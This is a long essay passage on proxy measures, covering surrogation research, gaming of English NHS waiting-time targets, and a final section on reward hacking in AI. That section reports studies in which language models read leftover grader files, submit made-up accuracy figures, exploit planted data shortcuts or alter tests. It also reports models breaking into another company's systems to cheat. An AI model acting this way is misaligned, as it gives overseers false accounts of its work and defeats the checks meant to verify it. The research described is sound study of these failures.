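Accounting researchers have tried to separate Merton's two explanations by experiment. They call the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may come to think that the customer survey score *is* customer satisfaction. If surrogation is only a response to pay, it should not appear when no pay depends on the measure, and it should stop when pay no longer depends on it. If people's aims or beliefs have changed, it should continue after that.

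The way people are paid affects surrogation. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments and found surrogation more common when participants' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Akinyele, in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, found significantly more of it among people on performance pay than among those on a fixed wage.

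But pay is not the whole explanation. Choi and colleagues found that the tendency persisted when they removed the incentive, and even when participants gave up money by pursuing the measure. In the experiment in *Surrogation*, participants who were given a measure surrogated even though no pay was attached to it. The paper attributes this to the measure taking less mental effort to think about than the real aim. Brain scans offer some support. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also respond more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. That fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, though a scan cannot show which of the two a person wants.

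These results rule out pay as the sole cause, but they do not show that participants had come to want the measure for its own sake. Participants may just have confused it with the aim. One way to find out is to point out the difference to them, and later experiments did something close to this. Choi and colleagues found that managers surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy, and Jeremiah Bentley found the same of people who could explain their decisions in writing. People who had adopted the measure as a goal would be unlikely to give it up so easily. So surrogation, at least in the laboratory, is mostly a confusion of the measure with the aim, and people can correct it.

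Bentley's work also suggests how such a mistake might harden. Participants who earned money by distorting their decisions in favour of a measure came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the outcome, perhaps because acting against one's own beliefs is uncomfortable. If the same happens over a thirty-year career, an official who began by following a rule to win promotion could end up sincerely devoted to it. That would join Merton's two explanations into one process, but laboratory sessions are too short to test it.

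People in the same organisation can also be at different points in this process. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff opened accounts for customers without their consent. NC State describes the scandal as a case of surrogation. That seems right for the executives, who had let the number of products sold to each customer stand in for their strategy of building long-term relationships. It does not fit the staff, because nobody who opens an account in secret believes that the customer wanted it. Kerr's explanation is enough to account for their behaviour, since they had a sales figure to meet.

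The no-pay experiments matter to anyone hoping to keep a measure harmless by attaching no consequences to it. Ridgway had already warned in 1956 that staff will treat a figure collected only for information as a definition of what matters in their job. Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?*, lists eight purposes for which public managers use measures, including motivating staff, setting budgets and learning what works, and concludes that no single measure suits all of them. The employment agency's interview count would have been a good basis for deciding how many interviewers to hire. But to use it safely for that, the agency would probably have had to keep it out of the reports supervisors used to rate their staff, and to talk to the interviewers mainly about the people they had placed.

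## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

In the early 2000s the British government published figures for every hospital in England, and managers with poor figures could lose their jobs, while interviewers in the employment agency that Blau studied risked a poor rating from their supervisor. Many of the most important figures measured how long patients waited. The effects are unusually well documented, partly because hospitals record when patients arrive and leave, and partly because England can be compared with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had similar health services without the same pressure. Some English hospitals and ambulance services falsified their figures or met the targets in ways that harmed patients. Waits still fell a long way, and there is good evidence that one of the targets saved lives.

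### Stars, sackings and time limits

The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and mostly free to patients. Public bodies called trusts run its hospitals and ambulances. Long waits had been a problem for 40 years when Tony Blair's Labour government set out to end them in England. From 2001 to 2005 each trust received an annual rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets, of which a small group of "key targets" mattered most. Good results could earn a trust more freedom from supervision, while bad ones brought public embarrassment and a higher risk that its managers would be dismissed. The management scholar Gwyn Bevan and the political scientist Christopher Hood describe the scheme in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) and, at greater length, in *What's measured is what matters* (2006). They call it "targets and terror" and compare it with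 Soviet planning.

Accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. The government raised the required share of patients each year, to 98 per cent by the end of 2004. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening ("category A") calls within eight minutes. That target dated from 1996, but many trusts had missed it by a wide margin until it became a key target for star ratings in 2002–03. The longest permitted wait for planned operations was 12 months by the end of March 2003 and nine months a year later.

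### What a spike at eight minutes means

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Graphs of these times show a spike at eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer, because nothing about traffic or geography makes an arrival after 7 minutes 50 seconds much more common than one after 8 minutes 10.

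The table gives invented figures for a service that answers 1,000 urgent calls.

| Response time | Calls expected from a smooth curve | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 minutes | 600 | 600 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 100 | 150 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 90 | 40 |
| Over 9 minutes | 210 | 210 |

An analyst estimates the middle column by fitting a smooth curve to the counts well away from the limit and using it to predict the counts close to the limit. There are 50 more calls than predicted just before eight minutes and 50 fewer just after. The service reports that it met the 75 per cent target, but its true figure is 70 per cent.

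Rounding could also cause a spike, because people who note times by hand tend to write round numbers. But rounding would also produce peaks at five and ten minutes, and it would shift times to eight minutes from both above and below. It would presumably appear in most trusts, whereas the inspectors found corrections in a third of them. Another innocent explanation is that crews drove faster to meet the target. But then some journeys of nine and a half minutes would have taken eight and a half, partly filling the gap after eight minutes.

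In emergency departments, real effort is a much more plausible explanation for the peak in recorded times at the target. A study found that waits peaked at four hours, although less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. The target gave a hospital as much credit for a patient who left after 3 hours 59 minutes as for one who left after an hour, and none for a patient who left after 4 hours 1 minute. Staff therefore had most to gain by attending to patients who were about to reach four hours. Many hospitals installed computer systems that warned doctors when a patient was nearing the limit, and one medical student said that names lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours. A doctor can respond by deciding at 3 hours 50 minutes whether to admit the patient, and the recorded time will be accurate. The peak at four hours therefore shows that the target changed what staff did,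 but not that they cheated.

A national patient survey provides a check on the hospitals' figures. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may overestimate long waits, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent in 2002–03, so patients also reported an improvement. The official figure was probably too high, but waits were getting shorter.

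### How trusts met the targets

Some of the methods that Bevan and Hood describe did not involve falsifying records. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Those ambulances could not answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a newspaper report of a death after a long delay. Under another target, nobody was supposed to wait more than 12 hours on a trolley for a bed. One response was to put the trolleys in hallways and classify them as beds.

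Ambulance services also had some choice over which calls to count. The share of emergency calls classed as category A varied among services from less than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent, and there was no clear rule about when the clock started. Several trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, where ambulances could reach more people within eight minutes. This would raise a trust's percentage, but rural patients might wait longer.

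The most serious documented harm was in eye care. A large hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, staff recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Bevan and Hood call this problem synecdoche, because the part that is measured is taken to stand for the whole. The star ratings had the same problem more generally. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

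It is hard to say how common deliberate falsification was. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following bad procedures made some of the adjustments, but others looked deliberate. The Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

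Trusts supplied much of the data on which the government judged them, but nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole", and suggest that it may have suited ministers, who were announcing the improvements, not to check the figures closely. The lack of auditing put honest managers at a disadvantage. A manager who truthfully reported 74 per cent could lose a star, while a neighbour who reached 75 by altering a few records kept one. Bevan and Hood thought that this disadvantage was increasing the proportion of trusts that gamed the targets.

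### England compared with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in English emergency departments stayed longer than four hours. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. Mason's study of 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals, summarised in the review *Emergency department crowding*, also found that the share leaving within four hours rose, from 83.9 to 96.3 per cent over four years. The median stay of admitted patients fell by 25 minutes. But these before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the target's effect from the effects of other changes in those years.

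For planned operations, there was a better comparison with the other three countries of the United Kingdom, whose health services had the same origins and much the same organisation. They also set targets, but without star ratings or the threat of dismissal. Bevan's university used this comparison as evidence in *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a submission to the REF, a national assessment of research. Bevan was not entirely detached, because he had been on secondment from 2000 to 2003 to the health inspectorate, which issued some of the star ratings.

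At the end of March 2003, virtually no patient on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for an operation, compared with 10 per cent of those on lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Reported waits in those three countries had not generally improved since 2000, while in England they fell sharply after star ratings began. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE summary of Bevan's research, concluded that there was "no doubt" that targets and terror had worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

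Falsified lists could explain a little of the difference between England and Scotland, but probably not most of it. If the 41 trusts the Audit Commission examined were typical, about 7 per cent of trusts deliberately misreported their waits. Even if those trusts had hidden all their long waits, honest figures from the rest would have shown many more year-long waits if England had been like Scotland. Honest mistakes were more common, but not all of them would have shortened the lists.

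A more important limitation is that the comparison covers only waits for operations, so it cannot show whether shortening them made other care worse, as happened with the eye patients. With only four countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of the threat of dismissal from that of England's other measures at the time, such as close monitoring of targets by a unit in the prime minister's office.

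### Did the four-hour limit save lives?

The four-hour limit applied to every English hospital at once, which left no comparable control group, and nobody had collected systematic data on A&E waits before it began. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) uses the spike at four hours instead. By 2011–12 hospitals faced fines as well as embarrassment. A hospital that missed the overall target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

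They first estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target, much as in the ambulance example. The target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent, for the patients it affected. Patients who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer waited 59 minutes less on average.

Measuring the effect on patients was harder. Suppose that, without the target, 1,000 patients would leave shortly before four hours and 2 per cent of them would die within a month. Another 500 would leave a little later, and 3 per cent of them would die within a month. With the target, all 500 leave before four hours instead. If leaving earlier did not change their risk of death, we would expect 35 deaths (20 + 15) among the 1,500 patients. If only 30 die, the target has prevented five deaths.

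This calculation assumes that hospitals did not choose which patients to hurry based on how ill they were. If staff hurried mainly the healthier patients, fewer than 35 would die even if the target had saved nobody. Gruber and colleagues compared the patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference between those hurried because of the target and the rest. This supports the assumption, although doctors notice things about patients that are not recorded.

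By this method, deaths within 30 days were 14 per cent lower among patients whose waits the target affected. One year after the visit, the reduction was 3 per cent, partly because more people in the comparison had died by then. Gruber and colleagues report the same 21 minutes and 14 per cent in the 2023 journal version.

The target also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more tests and admit more people to wards. The additional patients received so little hospital care that doctors apparently admitted them to stop the waiting-time clock. These admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatients by about 5 per cent.

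Gruber and colleagues found evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved the lives. The target cut waits by different amounts for more and less seriously ill patients, but changed their chances of admission by about the same amount. Between crowded and uncrowded hospitals, it changed the chances of admission by different amounts but cut waits by about the same amount. The effect on deaths differed with the seriousness of the illness but not with crowding, as would be expected if shorter waits were responsible. Most of the reduction in deaths was also in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment. In their summary for VoxEU, they caution that these comparisons are not causal, though they consider the evidence strong.

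Falsified times cannot easily explain the result. Changing 4 hours 10 to 3 hours 55 does not alter the patient's treatment or risk of dying, so such entries would make the target look less useful than it was. The study's main limitation is that it covers only patients inside the emergency department. It leaves out anyone harmed by a cancelled operation or an ambulance stuck outside, so the net effect on all patients was probably smaller than 14 per cent suggests. The net effect is unlikely to have been zero, since the harms that inspectors and surveys documented were much more sporadic than the pressure to get patients seen.

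### Why a crude target could still help

The most important reason is probably that waiting is close to what the health service cares about. A dead soldier in Vietnam was at best indirect evidence of progress towards a secure country. For someone with a serious infection, an hour less before treatment is itself a benefit. A hospital can therefore help its patients while thinking only about its percentage. (The economic models of delegation set out more exactly when a proxy helps.)

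Cheating also had limits. An ambulance service can record an eight-and-a-half-minute journey as under eight minutes without anyone noticing, but a 20-minute journey is harder to disguise. In 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of their most urgent calls within eight minutes. By the end of 2002–03 the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. Changing the times of calls that narrowly missed the limit could hardly have added 30 points. Classifying calls differently might have added more, so some doubt remains about how much faster the ambulances were.

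Before the targets, there was plenty of room for improvement. One nurse told researchers that patients had lain on trolleys for 12 hours, and that some who were there when the nurse went home at eight in the evening were still there in the morning. Even a badly designed rule would do some good if it made managers find beds for those patients. As the worst delays disappear, the same pressure brings less benefit, and a trust already at 97 per cent may find it easier to alter records than to speed up treatment further.

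Several findings would have shown that the four-hour target was no longer saving lives. The most direct would have been a calculation by Gruber and colleagues that gave the expected 35 deaths among the 1,500 patients instead of 30. Results from the patients' survey could have stopped improving while the official percentage kept rising. The share of patients leaving within four hours could also have risen without a fall in the number waiting 12 hours or more, because hurrying someone who has already waited five hours does not improve a hospital's four-hour figure.

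None of these checks depends on the trusts' honesty alone, but in the star-rating years nobody was responsible for all of them. Bevan and Hood recommended a body to audit performance data, inspectors who visit in person, and some randomness in what was measured and when. They compared the randomness to speed cameras, where drivers know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. A hospital that didn't know which week would be measured would have had to draft in extra staff every week.

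### Targets and performance in 2025 and 2026

Star ratings ended in 2005, but the four-hour target is still in force. In 2010 the government cut the required share of patients to 95 per cent, and in April 2011 the target became one of several quality indicators, according to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*. English hospitals last met the target for a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) puts performance at 70.8 per cent in 2022–23, the lowest point, and 74.9 per cent in 2025–26. That average includes some ten million visits to minor-injury units, where about 97 per cent of patients leave within four hours. In major emergency departments the figure was 60.9 per cent.

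A&E departments also became much busier, so weaker enforcement may not explain the whole decline. Attendances rose from 21.5 million in 2011–12 to 28 million in 2025–26, and hospital bed occupancy rose from 87 to 92 per cent. Patients who need a ward bed have to stay in A&E until one is free, and in April 2026 people who were well enough to go home occupied about one in seven bed-days. Between March 2021 and March 2025 hospitals increased their number of doctors by 34 per cent, with only a modest effect on waits. The National Audit Office describes one Scottish hospital that improved markedly after making the whole hospital answerable for emergency waits, although it also received £14.5 million.

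England still did better in 2024–25, when 73.9 per cent of its patients left within four hours, compared with 68.7 per cent in Scotland and 68.1 per cent in Wales. But all three countries now report the same measure, so this is much weaker evidence of the effect of targets than the 2003 comparison.

NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets since 2023. The latest is an annual average of 85 per cent by 2028–29. The earlier ones applied only to March, which made them easier to meet than a yearly average because winter is usually worst. The figure was 72.5 per cent in January 2026 and 77.1 per cent in March, just short of the 78 per cent required.

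The four-hour figure has improved since March 2023, but the share of patients at major and specialist departments who wait 12 hours or more has not. It was about 10 per cent in 2025–26, roughly the same as in March 2023, compared with about 3 per cent before the Covid-19 pandemic. The Office for National Statistics found that people who wait that long are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours. This does not prove that the wait caused the deaths, since patients who stay longer may be sicker. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than five million English patients that found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. Improvement at four hours with none at 12 is one of the warning signs described above, though full wards could produce the same pattern without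 any gaming.

In 2025 NHS England set its first numerical target for 12-hour waits, limiting them to 10 per cent of attendances, and it met the target in 2025–26. The number of these waits depends on when counting starts. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026) reported a record 71,517 waits of more than 12 hours in January, counted from the decision to admit a patient. There were about 1.7 million in 2025, or some 140,000 a month, when counted from arrival. Counting from arrival includes the time before the decision to admit, as well as patients who are never admitted.

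The gap in auditing has narrowed. NHS England (2026) notes that the statistics regulator accredited its A&E figures in July 2025, but the figures for waits of over 24 hours remain unvalidated and NHS England has concerns about their quality. In 2002, reclassifying a hallway trolley as a bed had helped a hospital to meet its target. In June 2026 NHS England published its first count of patients in corridors, an average of 2,241 in emergency departments and 669 on wards on any day in May.

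Ambulance services have a target of 30 minutes for the average response to their second most urgent category of call, and in 2025–26 they averaged 30 minutes 4 seconds. Because the target is an average, a minute saved counts equally on every call, and a trust gains nothing extra by getting a call just under a time limit. Trusts can still improve the average by reclassifying calls. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* describes a 2019 NHS review that proposed, among other changes, measuring the mean wait in emergency departments too, but the 95 per cent standard has stayed.

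The limit for planned treatment is now 18 weeks. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) reported that almost 66 per cent of patients on the list in September had waited less than that, the best result since 2021. The list grew for a third month running, to 7.38 million, according to COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026). A record number of new patients had joined it. Patients who have just joined have waited less than 18 weeks, so a rush of referrals raises the percentage even if nobody is treated sooner.

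Trusts can also shorten a waiting list by removing names that should no longer be on it, which is legitimate and often overdue. In The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*, Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, warned that without more openness about this "data cleaning" the public could mistake it for extra treatment. The published total doesn't distinguish patients who left the list after treatment from those whose names were removed in these checks.

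## Programs trained by reward, from a boat race to coding tests

The hospital managers who chased the four-hour figure knew that it stood for prompt care, even when they manipulated it. The first programs that engineers trained by reward knew nothing of their designers' aims. They received only a score, and training made whatever raised it more common. Two small experiments with video games show that such a program can go wrong because the score is badly chosen, and also when the score is exactly right. The language models of 2026 start with far more knowledge of what people want, yet many of them still take a shortcut to a high score when they find one.

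### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that rated each possible move by adding up weighted numbers for features such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. From time to time it paused to review its past games and work out which weights were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

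Wiener concluded that people who build learning machines lose their understanding of how the machines reach decisions, and may not react in time to stop them. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine in charge of nuclear weapons, which engineers could train only on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that anyone who uses a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

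His warning holds only if people cannot intervene. An owner who checked the warehouse every evening would lose some bottles but keep the company.

### How a score shapes a program

In *reinforcement learning*, designers build a program with many adjustable numbers, let it act, score the result and change the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Suppose a program reaches a fork and goes left or right with equal probability. Left earns 10 points and right earns 4, so its average is 7. Left is 3 points above the average and right is 3 below, so training raises the probability of going left. Once that probability is 0.8, the average is 8.8. Left is now only 1.2 points above it, but right is 4.8 below, so training keeps raising the probability until the program nearly always goes left. Training uses only the points, so if the designer wanted the program to go right but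 assigned the points backwards, it would learn to go left just as quickly.

The score also shapes the program from outside. The program at the fork need not represent points internally, and it keeps the learned behavior after training ends, without further reward.

These habits can be oddly specific. In early 2026, versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), OpenAI had trained the model with a second program that scored answers for a "Nerdy" personality and gave higher scores to those that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit.

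### The boat race

In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say that the aim is to finish the course quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the way, and the researchers rewarded the program for points. According to the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, the program found a sheltered lagoon with three targets and circled it endlessly, hitting them again and again. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored more than it could have by finishing the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presented the result as an example of what happens when designers misspecify a reward.

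Under this reward, circling the lagoon is the best way to play, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each, a boat that finishes earns 2,000. If each circuit earns 300, a circling boat passes 2,000 on its seventh lap and keeps scoring.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a *shaping* reward, given for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Shaping rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the program gains points for getting closer to the goal and loses the same number for moving away. A boat that returns to where it started then gains no points overall. The designer still has to reward finishing, since shaping only helps the program learn to finish.

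The boat race is a plain case of reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. As with the Hanoi rat bounty, the reward was for something that usually accompanied the aim. Unlike the rat farmers' deception, the fault was visible to anyone who watched the boat for a minute.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues looked for a case in which the reward was correct but the program still learned the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a figure starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. Software generated the levels, so the program could not succeed by memorising a few of them.

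In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it elsewhere. The program still avoided the dangers competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a program learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.

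To test whether the program was heading for the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the program reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The program had two parts, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to those estimates. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so the critic's estimates would have misled anyone using them to predict what the program would do.

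When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the program went for the coin far more often in the test, and adding more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the coin's position varied during training, but only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the program then found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information and also came to pursue the coin.

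Varying the training does not always fix the problem so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained a program to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese vary within a region around that corner, the program kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, the program earned points for opening chests, which needed keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This resembles Merton's account of a means becoming an end, though the program had no official's pride in procedure.

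Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a program that fails in a new setting has learned a wrong goal or has simply broken down. They compare how likely the program's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were running a fixed routine. In a small grid maze, they found a 0.9999 probability that a program was pursuing a goal when it reliably walked to the square where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a program that had memorised a single route and wandered when they moved its starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so in practice researchers change the setting and watch what the program does.

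### Outer and inner alignment

*Outer alignment* means that the reward matches what the designers intend. *Inner alignment* means that the goal the program learns matches the reward. The boat race is a failure of outer alignment, and CoinRun is a failure of inner alignment.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points for hitting targets | Points for collecting the coin |
| What the program did | Circled three targets | Ran past the coin to the end |
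| Score when it went wrong | Higher than for finishing the race | Usually nothing |
| Repair | Change the reward | Vary where the coin lies in training |

The score is the quickest way to tell the two failures apart. A program that hacks its reward scores well while doing the wrong thing, whereas the CoinRun program scored badly on the designers' reward as soon as the coin was moved. Among the stages of delegation, the boat race failed at the measure and CoinRun failed at the agent's own goal.

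In 2019 work, Evan Hubinger and colleagues use "inner" objective more narrowly than it is used here, to mean the objective of a program that itself searches for the best action. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not show such a search. CoinRun shows only that a program's behaviour can settle on the wrong target.

The distinction can also blur. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded the program for reaching the end of the level, believing that this would work just as well as rewarding it for getting the coin. Training would have gone exactly as before and produced the same program, but the fault would now count as outer. Calling a reward correct means claiming that it would also favour the intended behaviour in situations the program has not met. That is easy to check for a coin but much harder for a set of tests on a large piece of software, where researchers often cannot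 classify a failure as either kind.

### Training language models on tests

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, many of them in mathematics and programming. A *grader*, the automated process that scores the answers, might run the model's program against a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software. The model can pass by writing software that works, but it might also write the expected answers into the program or alter the tests.

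Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings that offer such an opening, five of them outside programming. In one, a model handles customer complaints and must end each conversation by sending a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers check whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, a model recording sales on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In a data-entry task, the file that should contain an article is empty, and the checker looks only at the format of the summary. In a programming task, one test requires a wrong answer, so only faulty code can pass every test.

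Every leading model the researchers tried exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. They also compared four pairs of models in which developers had made the second from the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited the settings more in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent, so a rate of 10 per cent would become 13.2 to 27 per cent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained this way. On average, the rate rose by 43 per cent in the settings outside programming and by 301 per cent, to about four times the earlier rate, in the programming settings. The researchers suggest that the rise was larger in programming because developers did much of the training on programming tasks.

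Part of the rise may be due to greater competence, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. Competence less easily explains the difference that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found between two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed from the same base. After its initial training, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. They completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8 and 81.2 per cent), but V3 took an illegitimate shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent.

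Even so, reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. V3 had seen many examples of how a helpful assistant behaves and R1-Zero had not, so the examples may have restrained V3 as much as the rewards encouraged R1-Zero. Taken together, the two studies show that this kind of training probably raises the rate, but it is less clear how much of the rise any one part of the training causes.

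### What makes a shortcut attractive

Thaman's tasks imitate ordinary technical work, such as searching logs or repairing data, and each can be done honestly. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead found a leftover grader file that listed the answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that nothing would load the program, and submitted an empty file with plausible figures it had made up. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure, wording that would fit the US Army discussions about "prudent risk".

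Thaman then made the honest route longer but left the shortcuts unchanged. Honest completions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and the rate of exploits rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate went from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. Two of Anthropic's Claude models that had never taken a shortcut on the standard tasks did so in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of cases, although increases that small could be chance for any one model. When Thaman linked tasks into sequences, the rate of exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first at which a model could not check its own work.

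In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put the shortcut into the data. They asked seven coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, to predict a number for each row of a table as accurately as possible. In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as a machine, and each row names its source. Suppose the number for machine 7 is always 5 units higher than its other measurements would suggest. An agent can look up machine 7's past numbers and do very well on a test that includes machine 7, but the lookup is useless on a hidden test made up of new machines. An agent can still predict part of the number without the lookup by using the other measurements.

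The researchers had two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge whether each final submission relied on the planted shortcut, and a model from outside the seven later gave similar verdicts. The two judged that 57.1 per cent of runs did, including 82.5 per cent on the task with repeated sources and 72.5 per cent on one with near-copies of the test rows in the training data. On a third task, where the labels were random and no legitimate method could predict them, the rate was 16.3 per cent. The overall rate fell from 70.7 per cent on tables with 100 rows to 47.9 per cent on those with 100,000, probably because more data makes the real pattern easier to find. It did not fall this way on the task with repeated sources, where looking up the answer was easy at any table size. Both studies suggest that how often a model takes a shortcut depends heavily on how much work the shortcut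 saves.

### Warnings and better-protected tests

Half of the runs in BAITBENCH included a written warning against these shortcuts. The warning cut the rate at which agents took them from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Most of the fall came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent. Four of the seven models did not change significantly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut 8.3 points more often with the warning than without it. Making agents briefly judge in writing whether each experiment was valid did not help.

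The result fits older figures, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in 2025 and reprinted by Rogero. On one task, a model hacked the reward 80 per cent of the time. The rate was still 80 per cent when the model was also told "Please do not cheat", and it was 95 per cent when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

More specific instructions work better. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit that each setting offered, the exploit rate fell for every model but one, which had started low. Invalid sales almost vanished. But designers can forbid only the exploits they know about, and in real use many will be unknown. The researchers also told models what to do if a task was impossible. When models were allowed to skip summarizing a missing article, all but one invented a summary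 in fewer than 3 per cent of runs. The permission helped much less in the coding settings. Wong and Gerras made a similar recommendation to the US Army when they asked generals to accept a truthful report of 85 per cent.

Thaman got the largest improvement by changing the environment rather than the model. The changes removed stray files, protected the checking scripts, varied intermediate results and verified each step. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases, while the share of tasks completed barely moved (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). This is encouraging because it means these models could mostly do the work honestly. However, the changes cover only exploits that somebody had thought of. Rogero describes agents that looked for a new route whenever engineers closed one. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, apparently to cheat on a test.

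### Why the rates differ so much

The figure of 57.1 per cent in one study is compatible with the range of 0 to 13.9 per cent in another, because the two studies counted different things.

Thaman's software flagged particular actions in the logs, such as reading a file that belongs to the grader. The judges in BAITBENCH looked at the finished submission. Their figure is broader in that it includes shortcuts the agent found by ordinary trial and error. It is also narrower, because on the coin-flip task agents often read test answers that the instructions had placed off limits and used them to choose between models, and the judges counted this only if the final submission depended on it.

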